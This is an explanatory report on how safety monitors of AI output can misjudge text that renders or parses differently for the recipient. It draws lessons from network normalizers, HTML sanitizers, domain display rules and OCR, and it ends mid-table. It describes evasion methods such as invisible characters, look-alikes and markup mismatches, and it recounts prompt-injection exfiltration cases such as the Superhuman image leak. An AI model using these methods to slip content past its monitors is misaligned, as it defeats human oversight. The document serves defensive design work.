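Even a short set of published rules can be read in different ways. Google tells browsers not to apply "these path canonicalizations" to the query, the part of an address after the question mark. In Mozilla's bug report *Some canonicalization should still apply to query string*, the reporter noticed that Firefox was failing to block some addresses on the blocklist. The reporter thought that "these" meant only the two steps for dots and slashes, and that Firefox was skipping too much. Mozilla fixed the problem in Firefox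 126.

AI monitors can adopt this practice almost unchanged for the links in an answer. If a monitor compares link destinations with a list of approved or blocked sites, it should canonicalize the destinations and the list entries in the same way. The monitor still checks only the address, and the site's owner can change the page later.

### Reading what the recipient reads

In the 1990s, many organizations looked for break-ins with monitors that read network traffic as it passed by. In 1998, Ptacek and Newsham argued in *Insertion, Evasion and Denial of Service* that this design was fundamentally flawed because the traffic doesn't contain enough information to work out what the receiving computer will do with it. The monitor may accept data that the computer discards, which they called insertion, or miss data that the computer accepts, which they called evasion. They tested four of the most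 popular products, and all four were vulnerable to every type of attack they tried.

These errors correspond fairly closely to the two directions of mismatch between raw and rendered text. Ptacek and Newsham had no fix to add to existing products, and concluded that such monitors needed a redesign before anyone could fully trust them.

*Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001) proposed a traffic normalizer. It sits in the path of the traffic and rewrites anything ambiguous before the monitor reads it, so that the monitor and the receiving computer are more likely to interpret it the same way.

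Handley and colleagues also considered three alternatives:

- Run a monitor on every receiving computer. It then knows how that computer interprets the traffic, but the organization loses the convenience of protecting a whole site with a few monitors.
- Give the monitor a database of every computer on the network. It would also need a model of every version of every operating system and application there.
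- Analyze each possible interpretation separately. This works if there are only a few, such as when some computers use Backspace to delete a character and others use Delete. If every new piece of traffic adds another two-way ambiguity, the number doubles each time, and 20 pieces produce more than a million interpretations.

Analyzing each interpretation separately looks more practical for AI output than for network traffic. A markdown renderer applies the same rules throughout an answer, so a monitor needs only one interpretation per renderer, however many ambiguous marks the answer contains. The four renderers that Lee and Kang tested would require at most four interpretations. Different versions and settings would add more, and the operator has to know which programs its users have.

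Some of the normalizer's repairs are safe, but others disrupt legitimate traffic. If two pieces of data claim the same position but have different contents, the connection was already faulty, so dropping one does no further harm. But each packet, a small unit of network data, also carries a counter that limits how far it can travel. If the counter is low, the monitor can't tell whether the packet will arrive. The normalizer can raise the counter, but this breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that depends on low values. Handley and colleagues thought that engineers often undervalued such uses, and let each site decide whether to raise the counter. A developer who deletes all tag characters from text faces a similar tradeoff, because this turns the Welsh flag emoji into a plain black flag.

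A normalizer placed between the outside network and the monitor cleans incoming traffic before the monitor reads it, but outgoing traffic reaches the monitor first. A site needs two normalizers, or one with the monitor built in, to clean traffic in both directions before it is checked. Likewise, cleaning users' prompts does not remove ambiguities in the model's answers.

An overwhelmed normalizer can stop traffic because everything passes through it, whereas an overwhelmed monitor that only watches traffic can't. But an attacker might overload the normalizer on purpose to cut off legitimate connections. API7's gateway has a similar weakness because it blocks requests when Azure's filter fails.

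Speed was less of an obstacle. A test version of the normalizer processed 100,000 packets a second in memory, and Handley and colleagues expected a version inside the operating system to keep up with a 100-megabit connection in both directions.

Web application firewalls, which inspect requests before they reach a website, can still miss an attack when they parse a request differently from the application behind them. Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025), in *WAFFLED*, tested five well-known firewalls and confirmed 1,207 such bypasses. According to the abstract, these affected all five firewalls, but a table in the paper marks Amazon's as not bypassed. They generated 373,670 requests specifically to find parsing differences, so the count doesn't measure how often a firewall misses an attack in normal traffic.

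Akhavani and colleagues recommend another normalizer, which checks each request strictly against current web standards and rewrites or blocks it if necessary. It dealt with every case in the study, which is encouraging, but the same team found the cases and built the tool, so other disagreements might get through. An equivalent tool for AI output would need a standard to enforce, and many texts that models write don't have one.

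### Repairing faulty input or rejecting it

A normalizer repairs some input and rejects the rest, and engineers have long disagreed about how much to repair. The traditional advice is to "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, trace its written form to a 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol, the basic rules for sending data between networks. The specification's author expected people to interpret some rules differently and wanted their programs to work together anyway.

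This tolerance was reasonable at the time, since specifications always have gaps and a usable network matters more than a perfect one on paper. Many engineers credit tolerance with much of the Internet's success. It also makes formats like HTML easier for non-experts, because a page still appears when its author makes a mistake.

Thomson and Schinazi object to software silently accepting input that the rules don't cover, though they agree that it should survive faults and attacks. When programs tolerate a mistake, whoever made it has no reason to fix it, and every new program has to tolerate it too. For example, some servers dropped an encrypted connection if the other computer's opening message ended with an empty field. These servers were so common that other developers had to arrange their messages to avoid the bug.

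Thomson and Schinazi therefore recommend stopping with an error in such cases and explaining the error to whoever caused it, because people notice and fix mistakes that stop their software from working. This only works if they can update the software, and those who can't may lose access. The Internet Architecture Board approved and published the document with broad but not unanimous support, because some engineers doubted that the advice applies in every situation.

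A specification can also avoid the dilemma by defining what to do with faulty input. BGP, which networks use to exchange routes, originally required a network to reset its connection after receiving an invalid update. Many networks responded more mildly, such as by ignoring only the affected route. A 2015 standard adopted this approach and gave precise rules for different errors. With such rules, a monitor can work out how the recipient will handle an error.

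Markdown has this kind of definition in CommonMark, which assigns a structure to every text. A monitor can't reject invalid markdown because there isn't any, but an operator can set stricter rules, such as requiring the outer fence of a code block to be longer than any fence inside it. If an answer breaks a rule, the application can explain the error to the model and ask for a new version. Thomson and Schinazi recommend this feedback, and a model can respond to it without waiting for a software update. An operator who distrusts the model might prefer not to explain the error, since the details could teach the model what the monitor accepts.

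Some security tools go further and treat strange input as hostile. *Canonicalize*, the documentation for a decoding function in the BoxLang programming language, states that normal users don't produce data encoded more than once and that developers should treat it as an attack. The café address in the table would fail that test, and so would a model's explanation of how the address works. Double encoding in AI output is a reason to look more closely, but blocking every instance would stop some ordinary programming help.

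### Cleaning the page instead of the string

Many websites let visitors format their comments with HTML. If a site accepted any HTML, a visitor could plant a script that runs in other people's browsers, an attack known as cross-site scripting. Websites therefore use sanitizers, which parse the HTML into a tree of elements, such as headings, links and images, and remove the ones the site doesn't allow.

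Most sanitizers then turn the tree back into a string. The browser must parse that string again to display the comment, and *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()* (Braun, 2025) explains that the second result can differ from the one the sanitizer approved. HTML can change when it is written out and parsed again, and its structure also depends on where it is inserted. For example, a browser keeps table-cell tags inside a table but ignores them in an ordinary paragraph. Most sanitizers parse the text without knowing where it will go.

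Braun and his colleagues designed a browser function, setHTML, that takes a string and a place on the page. The browser parses the string once, for that place, removes unwanted elements from the resulting tree, and inserts the tree directly. The function never returns a cleaned string, so a developer can't accidentally use the result somewhere else. WICG's *HTML Sanitizer API* adds that browser makers can keep the sanitizer up to date with their own parsers, which is harder for an outside program.

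Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* announced in February 2026 that Firefox 148 was the first browser to include the standard version. Mozilla expected other browsers to follow soon.

In Mozilla's example, a heading contains an image with a script attached, and the sanitizer keeps the heading but removes the whole image. A chat application that used this setting would also prevent a model's answer from leaking data through an image request, but it would lose harmless images too.

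Since 2009, Mozilla has promoted an earlier defence, Content Security Policy, which lets a site restrict the scripts, images and other material that a browser loads. Mozilla says too few sites adopted it because it required major changes to their design and continuing review by experts. By contrast, developers can often adopt setHTML by replacing a single line of code. Application developers will probably be just as reluctant to adopt an AI monitor's check if it requires a redesign.

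WHATWG's HTML standard also covers text that arrives in pieces, as chat answers usually do. Its section *Dynamic markup insertion* defines functions that sanitize HTML while the browser is receiving and parsing it. The browser keeps track of the structure between pieces, so a tag can start in one piece and end in the next. The functions accept only text, so a developer who has bytes must decode them first. If a character is split between pieces, like the blue heart that GPT-4o split between two tokens, a suitable decoder waits for the rest of it.

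An AI monitor can also parse an answer and judge its visible words, code blocks, and link destinations. This is more reliable than searching the string for patterns if the recipient's program parses the answer the same way. If a chat application converts markdown to HTML and then sanitizes the HTML, the sanitizer can't restore a code block that the markdown parser closed too early.

A sanitizer also has an easier task than a monitor, since it can apply a list of permitted elements without understanding the text. It would accept a paragraph of dangerous instructions, because paragraph elements are permitted.

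### When browsers show the encoded name

A person may misread a domain name that the browser reads correctly. Domain names originally contained only basic Latin letters, digits and a few other characters. To support other alphabets, browsers convert a name such as öbb.at into an encoded form, xn--bb-eka.at, before they look it up. This encoding, called Punycode, is hard to read, but it distinguishes names that look the same on screen.

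Browsers normally show a domain's readable name and switch to Punycode when they find something suspicious. Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome* describes the rules for Chrome, which checks each part of a name separately.

| Characters in the name | What Chrome shows |
|---|---|
| Latin and Cyrillic letters mixed | Punycode |
| Basic Latin letters mixed with Japanese | Readable name, if it passes the other checks |
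| European and Bengali digits mixed | Punycode |
| Only Cyrillic letters that look Latin, ending in .com | Punycode |
| The same letters, ending in .ru | Readable name, if it passes the other checks |
| googlé.com | Punycode, because it matches a popular site without the accent |

Stricter rules would harm people who use these alphabets normally. Chromium developers once turned off a check for names made entirely of look-alike characters because it would have flagged the German word "bücher", the Swedish "färgbolaget" and рф, Russia's Cyrillic domain ending. The current rule is narrower and depends partly on the domain's ending.

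Until 2012, Firefox showed readable names only under domain endings whose registries, the organizations that manage them, had satisfied Mozilla that they prevented deceptive registrations. Mozilla's *IDN Display Algorithm* explains that this protected users well, but readable names didn't work under many endings, and a lot of new ones were about to appear. Firefox then began to show readable names under other endings too, if all the letters in a name came from one script or an approved combination of scripts.

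Mozilla knew that this test would accept "scope" spelled entirely in Cyrillic letters. It considered the registries responsible for stopping such names and didn't want to treat non-Latin scripts as second-class. Firefox has since added checks for confusable letters, according to Punycoder, but its rules still differ from those of Chrome and Safari. A monitor therefore can't always predict whether a person will see the readable name or its Punycode form.

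Chrome has a second defence for people who overlook the address. It shows a full-page warning if a name has the same skeleton as that of a popular site or one the person has recently used. Password managers don't need to compare skeletons to guard against lookalike names, because they fill in a password only if the domain matches exactly.

A chat application could apply the browser's display rule to links, showing the encoded destination when a domain name fails the browser's tests. The person could still follow the link, so a false alarm would do less harm than blocking the whole answer. The rule is much less useful for ordinary sentences because they often mix alphabets for good reasons and there is no list of popular sentences to compare them with.

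### Where the analogy breaks down

Canonicalization works for web addresses because a standard or a service has decided which differences to ignore. Nobody has done this for meaning in natural language. "We open at nine" and "Our doors are closed until 9 a.m." give a visitor the same information, but no fixed set of rules reduces them to one sentence, let alone all their translations. An AI monitor can use canonicalization to remove differences in spelling and encoding, but a classifier or a person still has to judge what the text means.

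The same text can also have different uses. A web server treats a file path it receives as a path, while an AI may quote the same path in a lesson. MITRE's page about file paths contains a path that a safe program should reject, so a filter that blocked this string everywhere would also block the page that explains how to defend against it.

Web security tools can often treat strange input as hostile, or at least reject it without doing much harm. But models produce a lot of strange text by accident, such as broken code blocks, so a strict rule for AI output will catch many mistakes that aren't attacks. Asking the model to try again takes time and may produce another mistake.

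The biggest practical difference is that an AI company may not know which programs will receive the text it checks. A web server checks text that it will use itself, and a web firewall usually protects an application its operator knows. One AI answer may go to a website, a phone app, a terminal and another model, each with its own parser. OWASP tells developers to make output safe for all target systems, which requires knowing what those systems are. The operator of a chat application can usually find out, but a company that sells access to its model can't, because its customers write their own applications and can change them without telling it.

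## Does judging a picture of the rendered text work better?

When a person will read an answer on a screen, a monitor can judge a picture of the text instead of its code points. Both spellings of é then look the same, and an invisible character inside "funding" disappears. The monitor can turn the picture back into text with optical character recognition (OCR), as Microsoft's email filter does, and judge the result. Alternatively, a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can judge the picture directly.

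Many existing guards can't judge pictures of text. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested one guard that accepts images and two that accept only text. The guard that accepts images blocked 99 of 100 harmful requests, both as text and as pictures of the same words. The text-only guards blocked none of the pictures.

### A test with altered Chinese characters

The closest thing to a direct comparison of text and pictures is *SinoGlyphBench* (September 2026), a Chinese moderation benchmark. Wang, Wang and colleagues took 980 messages from three existing collections of online posts and changed how some of the characters were written.

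Many Chinese characters consist of smaller components. For example, 加 ("add") combines 力 and 口. One kind of change writes the components side by side as separate characters. The other also uses symbols from other scripts that resemble the components. Two annotators looked at 572 altered characters without context and identified the original 99.13% of the time. This shows that people can recover the characters, but the test didn't measure how easily someone would read a whole altered sentence at normal speed.

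Twelve models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the messages into four categories: hostile to a group, otherwise abusive, benign, or too unclear to judge. The first two count as harmful. Each model judged the original and altered versions of a message under the same conditions, which produced 176,916 pairs of decisions.

The models repeated 75.7% of the correct decisions they had made on the originals. The share of harmful messages they missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of other messages they wrongly called harmful rose by 4.7 points.

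The models lost a quarter of their correct decisions, but accuracy over the four categories fell by only 5.0 points. They were right on only about half of the originals, so the loss came to about 12 decisions out of every 100 pairs, and about 7 wrong decisions became right.

The low starting accuracy is partly because the messages are hard to label. Before the annotators resolved their disagreements, their agreement on the four categories was 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The change between two versions of the same message is therefore more informative than the accuracy on either one.

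The results also depended on which words changed. The models kept 77.3% of their correct decisions when only the words that determined the label changed, 81.6% when only the other words did, and 68.3% when both did. The loss in the second case is a little surprising, because the words that determined the label were unchanged. False alarms rose by 4.8 points in that case, so the models may have treated strange writing as a bad sign in itself. Wang and colleagues warn against this, since dialect, creative typography and mixed scripts are not harmful.

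The models also had to transcribe each message and write down what they thought it meant before choosing a label. Among the altered messages, the first clear error was in the transcription 24.8% of the time, in the recovered meaning 12.0%, and in the label 32.8%. These shares depend on how strictly one compares the transcriptions, but they suggest that better reading would fix only some of the errors.

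### Why the result reverses

To compare text with pictures, Wang and colleagues used a smaller set of 157 messages, chosen so that the decisive words and the rest offered equal opportunities for changes. All 12 models judged the text, but only 10 accept pictures, so the middle column of this table averages the published text results for those 10 for a fairer comparison. Each figure is the share of originally correct decisions that the models kept after the changes, with a general prompt that didn't mention deliberate alterations.

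| Kind of change | Text, 12 models | Text, 10 models | Picture, same 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters split into components | 83.6% | 82.6% | 78.1% |
| Components replaced by foreign look-alikes | 76.2% | 76.1% | 80.7% |

In this test, switching from text to pictures neither helped nor hurt overall, but the effect depended on how the message was altered. Pictures were about 4.5 points worse for split characters and about 4.5 points better for look-alikes. On average across the two, the models kept about 79% of their correct decisions with either format. On the unaltered messages, the same 10 models were right 64.4% of the time with text and 64.3% with pictures.

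This is probably because a model reading the text receives the code points of foreign symbols, while a model looking at the picture receives shapes close to the familiar characters. When a character is only split into parts, the text still consists of real Chinese characters with exact code points, so a picture just adds a chance of misreading them.

The benchmark doesn't test this explanation directly, but two other results fit it. The two kinds of change were 6.5 points apart when the 10 models judged text, but only about 2.5 points apart when the messages were pictures, where the changes look more alike. When people compared the two versions of a message, they preferred the look-alikes in 148 of 200 cases and the split characters in 20.

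Not every model followed the average. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with pictures for both kinds of change, while Qwen3-VL-32B did better. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept at least 94% of its correct decisions in every combination. An operator may therefore gain more by choosing a better model than by switching between text and pictures.

Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt that warned the models about deliberate alterations and described clues to look for. This added only 1.0 to 1.5 points on average for both text and pictures.

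The benchmark covers one language, and its results may not apply to languages written in alphabets, whose letters don't usually split into meaningful parts. Nearly all the pictures used one clean font in black on white. The 12 models were general-purpose models given a moderation prompt, not guards trained for moderation, and newer models may do better. The messages also had no links, hidden passages or markup, so the benchmark couldn't measure the main disadvantage of pictures, that they leave things out.

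### Turning the picture back into text

OCR lets an operator keep an existing text monitor. *When Vision Fails* (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence that renders the incoming text as an image, reads it with OCR, and gives the result to the original model. When the group tested this on a translation model in 2022, it undid every change made with invisible characters and most of those made with look-alikes. But OCR mistakes lowered the translation score on ordinary text by about 6%. The 2023 paper showed that some text that people can still read misleads OCR and vision models too.

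Newer OCR programs are much better, as a benchmark of general questions shows. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models on the same 1,500 questions as text and as pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 1.6 points when the questions were pictures, but GPT-5.2 lost 11.7. For two smaller models, Liu and colleagues also ran the pictures through three OCR programs first. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

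| How the model received the question | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| As text | 59.1 | 59.3 |
| As a picture | 52.3 | 50.2 |
| Through Tesseract, an older OCR program | 33.2 | 35.4 |
| Through DeepSeek-OCR | 55.3 | 55.3 |
| Through PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 56.0 | 56.9 |

Tesseract did far worse than letting the model read the picture itself, while the two newer programs did better. The best result for each model was still 2 or 3 points below plain text. The questions include formulas and code, which are probably harder to recognize than ordinary sentences. A monitor would lose this kind of accuracy across all the answers it checks, though few of them are likely to contain deceptive characters.

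An OCR program's average error rate is also a poor guide to how well a model will use its output. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, found only a weak correlation (0.238) between the share of words that models misread and their accuracy on questions in pictures. They suspect that misreading a few important words matters more than the total number of misread words. For example, dropping the "not" from a safety instruction hardly changes the error rate but reverses the instruction's meaning.

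Performance drops most on code. Several models scored zero on a Python programming test when they first transcribed the picture and then worked from the transcription. Sun and colleagues think transcription removes indentation, the spaces at the start of a line. In Python, indentation determines which lines belong to a loop or a condition, so a monitor could judge a different program or one that doesn't run.

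### Reading without thinking

Sun and colleagues tested seven models and found that they did worse with pictures of text mainly because they reasoned less, not because they misread the text. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 618 characters in response to text but 32 in response to a picture. On school math problems, its accuracy fell from 93.6% with text to 30.7% with pictures. When it first transcribed the picture and then solved the problem from that transcript in a second step, its accuracy rose to 94.8%.

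Training can also fix this. After Sun and colleagues trained the model on pictures paired with its own reasoning from the text versions, it solved 92.7% of the problems from pictures. The weakness seems to come from how developers train the models and may not last. A monitor that reasons before its verdict could have the same weakness now, so its operator should compare its verdicts on the same content shown as text and as pictures.

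Models can even do better with pictures than with text. On questions about scientific papers, GPT-5.2 was right 77.3% of the time when given images of the pages and 51.9% when given their text. Sun and colleagues think this is because models have seen many real documents during training. They didn't test moderation, but a monitor might benefit in the same way from seeing an ordinary web page as a picture.

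Guards that accept images also vary widely in how well they judge them. *SingGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 score of 91.4 out of 100 for the best guard in its tests of photographs, memes and other images, while LlamaGuard3-Vision scored 0.25 at detecting weapons. These tests don't include pictures of chat answers, so they don't measure how well the guards would read one. But an operator can't assume that a guard judges images well just because it accepts them. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) notes that moderation systems may also miss part of a harmful message when the lettering in an image is misspelled or distorted.

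### What OCR costs in practice

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) measured the speed and false alarms of a tool that uses OCR to find hidden instructions in documents. The tool first searches a document's stored text for passages that resemble instructions to an AI. It then renders the part of the page where each suspicious passage should be, reads that image with the OCR program Tesseract, and raises an alarm if some of the suspicious words are missing.

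Murray ran it on 3,257 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference. It raised three alarms, all false and all caused by OCR errors, two on letters from outside the English alphabet and one on very small print. This rate of about 0.09% depends on the first step, because words must look like an instruction, as well as be missing from the picture, to raise an alarm. A monitor that reported every difference between the text and the picture would raise many more.

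The tool also found at least part of the hidden instruction in all 113 real documents that had one, and did not flag six documents whose instructions were visible. However, Murray had found most of these documents by searching for well-known phrases, some of which are on the tool's list, so the tool might do less well with unfamiliar wording.

On a 2021 laptop, the tool took an average of 68 seconds per paper, or about 62 hours for the whole set. A separate set of mostly short documents, many of them résumés, took 44 seconds each. That is acceptable for a conference that checks each paper once, but far too slow for a chat. The times don't translate directly to chat answers, though, because they include the search for suspicious phrases, and a company would use faster hardware. Streamed answers would also add work, since the monitor would need a new picture each time more text arrived.

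### What a picture leaves out

A picture shows only what a program draws at one moment, but the recipient may use more of the answer than that.

| Missing from the picture | How it can still matter |
|---|---|
| The destination of a link | The person clicks on the label |
| A collapsed section | The person opens it |
| Text further down the page or beyond the edge of a code box | The person scrolls |
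| Invisible characters | The person copies the text and pastes it into another program |
| The description of an image | A screen reader speaks it to a blind user |
| A tool call or other structured data | A program carries it out |

For some of these, the monitor can take a better picture by opening every collapsed section and then capturing the whole page instead of only the first screen. It could also print each link's destination beside its label, although the picture would then no longer match what the person sees.

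A picture is a poor basis for judging text that is mainly meant to be pasted somewhere else. A person who copies a command from an answer may get characters that the picture couldn't show, and a copy button may supply the markdown source instead of the displayed text. The program that runs the command uses the copied characters, which may differ from what the person saw and approved.

When the recipient is a program, such as a code extractor or a tool, there may be nothing to take a picture of, because the program works from the text of the answer. An operator could still draw the tool call as a picture, but this would only add OCR errors to text that the monitor could read exactly.

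A picture can also include text that a person wouldn't notice. Murray found that Tesseract, an OCR program, could read nearly white letters on a white page, so Murray's tool blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR. Without the blur, the tool would have treated these hidden words as visible. An operator who wants to judge what a person sees has to decide how faint or small text must be to count as invisible.

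### Different fonts and devices

Two people may see different pictures of the same answer, and a monitor usually has only one of them. For example, one phone draws the Welsh flag where another draws a black one, and a narrow window may hide the end of a long line of code.

Font also affects how well a monitor reads. Sun and colleagues found that changing the font alone could move a model's accuracy by up to 47 points, with fonts that imitate handwriting giving the worst results. Liu and colleagues found that GLM-4.1V-9B lost an average of 3.1 points when it read questions as pictures, but 7.7 when the letters were very small and 9.2 when they imitated handwriting. The loss nearly disappeared with standard fonts at a comfortable size.

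Ordinary fonts can matter too. Wang and colleagues tried a second font with two models from the Intern family, and it improved some results and worsened others. With the prompt that warned about alterations, the second font lowered the share of correct decisions kept on fully altered look-alike text from 76.5% to 63.3%. With another prompt, it raised the share for split characters from 60.9% to 68.7%.

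An operator can choose a large, clear font for the monitor, whatever font the user sees. This should reduce reading errors, but it also weakens the reason for using a picture. For example, if the monitor's font clearly distinguishes a capital I from a lowercase L, the monitor will read "paypaI" differently from a person whose font doesn't.

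## Can the checked text and the delivered text be made the same?

Whichever form a monitor judges, the user may receive a different one. An operator can try to make the two match by cleaning an answer before the check and delivering the cleaned version, or by stopping the display from doing things the monitor can't follow. If the forms still differ, the operator can check two of them and treat a difference as a warning.

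### Clean once, then deliver the same text

In the first design, the application decodes an answer and removes unwanted characters before the monitor reads it. If the monitor approves, the application sends exactly that string to the user. Neither the monitor nor the user receives an invisible character inside "funding" or a message written in tag characters.

If users receive the cleaned text, they lose every joiner, flag or superscript that the cleaning removes, so the rules have to remove less than those for a temporary copy.

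GitHub applies a similar idea to input. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* explains that GitHub filters out hidden characters, such as HTML comments, before passing a user's text to its coding agent. HTML comments are notes in a page's source that browsers don't display, so removing them brings the text the agent reads closer to what people see on the website. Microsoft says this reduces the chance of hidden instructions reaching the agent, but gives no measurements.

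Any change made after the check can make the delivered text differ from the checked text again. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, uses the term "trust inheritance" for systems in which one component accepts another's output without rechecking it. He recommends repeating the safety check on decoded or repaired text before anything acts on it. By that rule, an application that translates an approved answer would also need to check the translation. To catch accidental changes, the application can compare a hash of the approved text with a hash of the text it is about to send.

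That comparison can't cover what another company's software does after delivery. For example, *Formatting message text*, Slack's documentation for developers, describes several ways the messaging service changes messages.

| What an app sends | What Slack does with it |
|---|---|
| "It's Friday 🎉" | Converts it to "It's Friday :tada:" |
| A plain web address | Turns it into a link |
| "@here", with automatic parsing on | Notifies the active members of the channel |
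| A date code | Shows the date in each reader's own time zone |
| A code for a private channel | Shows the channel's name, or only a generic label to people without access |

An app that retrieves its own message may therefore get different text from what it sent, even though nothing went wrong. Some of the changes also have effects outside the message. Slack warns that an app passing on text from another service could accidentally notify a whole workspace if the text contains "@everyone". A monitor could read that text correctly and still fail to predict the notification.

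Slack messages can also contain two texts. A developer can build a message from layout blocks and supply a separate text field, and mobile notifications use only that field. If the two don't match, a phone notification can show words that aren't in the message, so a monitor has to check both.

Developers can turn some of this off. According to Slack's *Text object*, a setting called "verbatim" stops Slack from automatically turning addresses and channel names into links. The setting is off by default. Turning it on makes the result more predictable, but Slack still processes markdown formatting, so the sender can't make Slack display the text unchanged.

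### Limit what the display can do

An operator can also remove display features that attackers exploit. Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model writes. A classifier that looks for suspicious image addresses is probabilistic, while a chat window that never loads images from other servers is a deterministic defence against leaks through images. Microsoft deterministically blocked this kind of leak after Johann Rehberger reported one, and took similar steps against certain untrusted links.

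Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (June 2025) describes similar rules for Gemini. The application doesn't display images from external addresses. It also uses Safe Browsing to find suspicious links and replaces them with the words "suspicious link removed". This is better than silently deleting a link because the reader knows that something is missing. Google doesn't report how many harmful links it misses or how many harmless ones it removes. In a later account, Google says it can adapt such rules to new attacks with a simple configuration update.

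Blocking all outside images also blocks useful charts and photographs, so some developers allow images from approved sites. In January 2026, Willison described how this had failed in Superhuman, an email assistant. Its rules allowed images from a Google domain that hosts documents, but did not account for Google Forms, which is on the same domain and can store data sent to it. An instruction planted in one email made the assistant send the contents of dozens of others to an attacker's form. Superhuman has fixed the flaw.

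OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on trusted sites: they may redirect visitors to other sites. OpenAI therefore checks the exact address against an index of public addresses. The index is compiled by a crawler, a program that explores the web, with no access to users' conversations. An agent can load an address automatically if it is in the index. Otherwise, the system tells the agent to try another site or warns the user before opening the link.

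Suppose the crawler has recorded a museum's page at `/visit/hours`. An agent can open that page without asking. If a planted instruction makes the agent add the user's name to the address, the new address probably won't be in the crawler's index, so the agent can't open it without asking. The rule doesn't require anyone to decide whether the museum is trustworthy, because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain the user's private data.

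OpenAI says this protects only against leaks through the address itself. The page may still be misleading or contain harmful instructions. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* adds that small amounts of information can still leak, and suggests stopping an agent from visiting the same address repeatedly in one session.

The rule can also cause false alarms. Some websites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, and *ChatGPT generated links* explains that users then have to confirm every link to those sites. Even a link that reveals something may be useful, such as a car search that includes the user's city. OpenAI warns that frequent false alarms can train people to click through without thinking. A specific warning should help, and *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes one that shows users what information would be sent. OpenAI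 calls such cases rare but gives no number.

GitHub uses warnings for unusual characters because people often have good reasons to write them. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) introduced one for characters that control the direction of text, which writers may need when they mix Hebrew or Arabic with English. They can also make code appear in a different order from the one a computer reads. GitHub tells people who use these characters intentionally to ignore the warning. In May 2025, GitHub (2025) added a warning for hidden Unicode text, which advises readers to open the file in an editor that shows the characters and check that they are necessary.

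Two weeks later, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, drew attention to a problem that GitHub's new warning didn't cover. A look-alike letter can change where a web address leads without looking different in a code editor, as heise online's *New attack scam on GitHub and Co* explains. A reader who mentioned the warning in response to Stenberg's post, daniel.haxx.se's *detecting malicious unicode* (2025), was told that it didn't help in this case. GitHub told Stenberg the same day that it was working on a fix, and curl's developers added their own automated check.

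Schwarz recommends displaying invisible characters as escape codes, only in code and database queries, and asking for confirmation before releasing the text. A soft hyphen inside "therapist" would appear as `thera\u00adpist`, so a person could see it too. Escape codes would make ordinary Persian hard to read. The application's copy button must copy the escape code, or the hidden character will return when the person pastes the text.

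Display restrictions can't stop actions that don't involve a display. Microsoft notes that an agent with permission to write to a public code repository could leak data there without using an image or a link. Microsoft therefore restricts what data an application can access, and sometimes requires the user's consent. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. Microsoft acknowledges that this makes products less convenient. The user sees only what the screen shows, so approving the draft would also send any hidden characters in it.

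### When another company controls the display

Both designs work best when the company that checks the text also controls how it appears. Google's 2025 account covers the Gemini app and Gemini in Google Workspace, its office software. Companies that build their own applications on the same model have to write their own display rules.

Messaging apps such as Slack and Discord fetch the links in a message to show a title and a preview image, and Telegram has a similar feature. According to PromptArmor, a security company, such a preview can leak data in a link's address without anyone clicking on it. PromptArmor found that an AI agent called OpenClaw was exposed to this by default when people used it through Telegram. Even if the agent's developers removed every image from its answers, the messaging app would still contact the server to prepare a preview.

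Senders can sometimes turn off link previews. In *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, Willison (2024) reports Rehberger's observation that apps posting to Slack can do this for their own messages. The messaging service has to offer the setting and the developer has to use it, and a company that only supplies the model controls neither.

Such a company can still reduce the risk by removing remote images and unwanted invisible characters before the text leaves its servers. It could also offer a plain-text version of each answer, with less markup to interpret, for applications that don't need formatting. Customers would need to know which version the company checked, so that they could run another check if they changed the text.

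### Check two versions and compare them

An operator who has no control over the display can still check both versions of the text. Schwarz recommends such "dual-view checks", which inspect both the raw bytes and the canonical text and raise an alert if normalization has removed control or formatting characters from the raw version.

This rule is narrower than an alert for every difference. The system raises an alert if normalization removes a tag character, but not if it joins an e and its accent into é. The rule still needs exceptions, because the Persian non-joiner is also a formatting character. Schwarz also recommends recording which characters the program removed or replaced, and requiring approval if risky characters appear near code or database queries.

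Schwarz reports no deployment or false alarm rate for his proposal. The closest measurement comes from Murray's OCR tool for documents, which can compare texts without knowing how someone hid the instructions. The tool found the hidden instructions in all 26 test documents, which Murray created using nine hiding methods.

Murray compares the smallest area of the page that contains the suspicious passage. If it compared whole pages, a visible copy of the same words elsewhere could hide the difference. Murray would miss words that appear only in the rendered page, such as text in an embedded image, so a monitor of AI answers would need to check for words missing from either the source text or the rendered page.

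An operator can have a monitor judge each version separately and act if it finds either one harmful, instead of raising an alarm whenever the two differ. This produces fewer pointless alerts about flags and accents, but it works only if the monitor recognizes the harmful content in at least one version.

### How much a second check adds

Suppose one check reads the raw text and another reads the normalized text. Each catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and the application raises an alarm if either check flags an output. For both harmful and harmless outputs, the combined rate depends on how often both checks flag the same output. It equals the sum of the two checks' rates minus the share of outputs that both flag, which would otherwise be counted twice.

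| How the two checks' errors relate | Harmful outputs caught | Harmless outputs flagged | False alarms per million harmless outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| They make the same errors | 90% | 1% | 10,000 |
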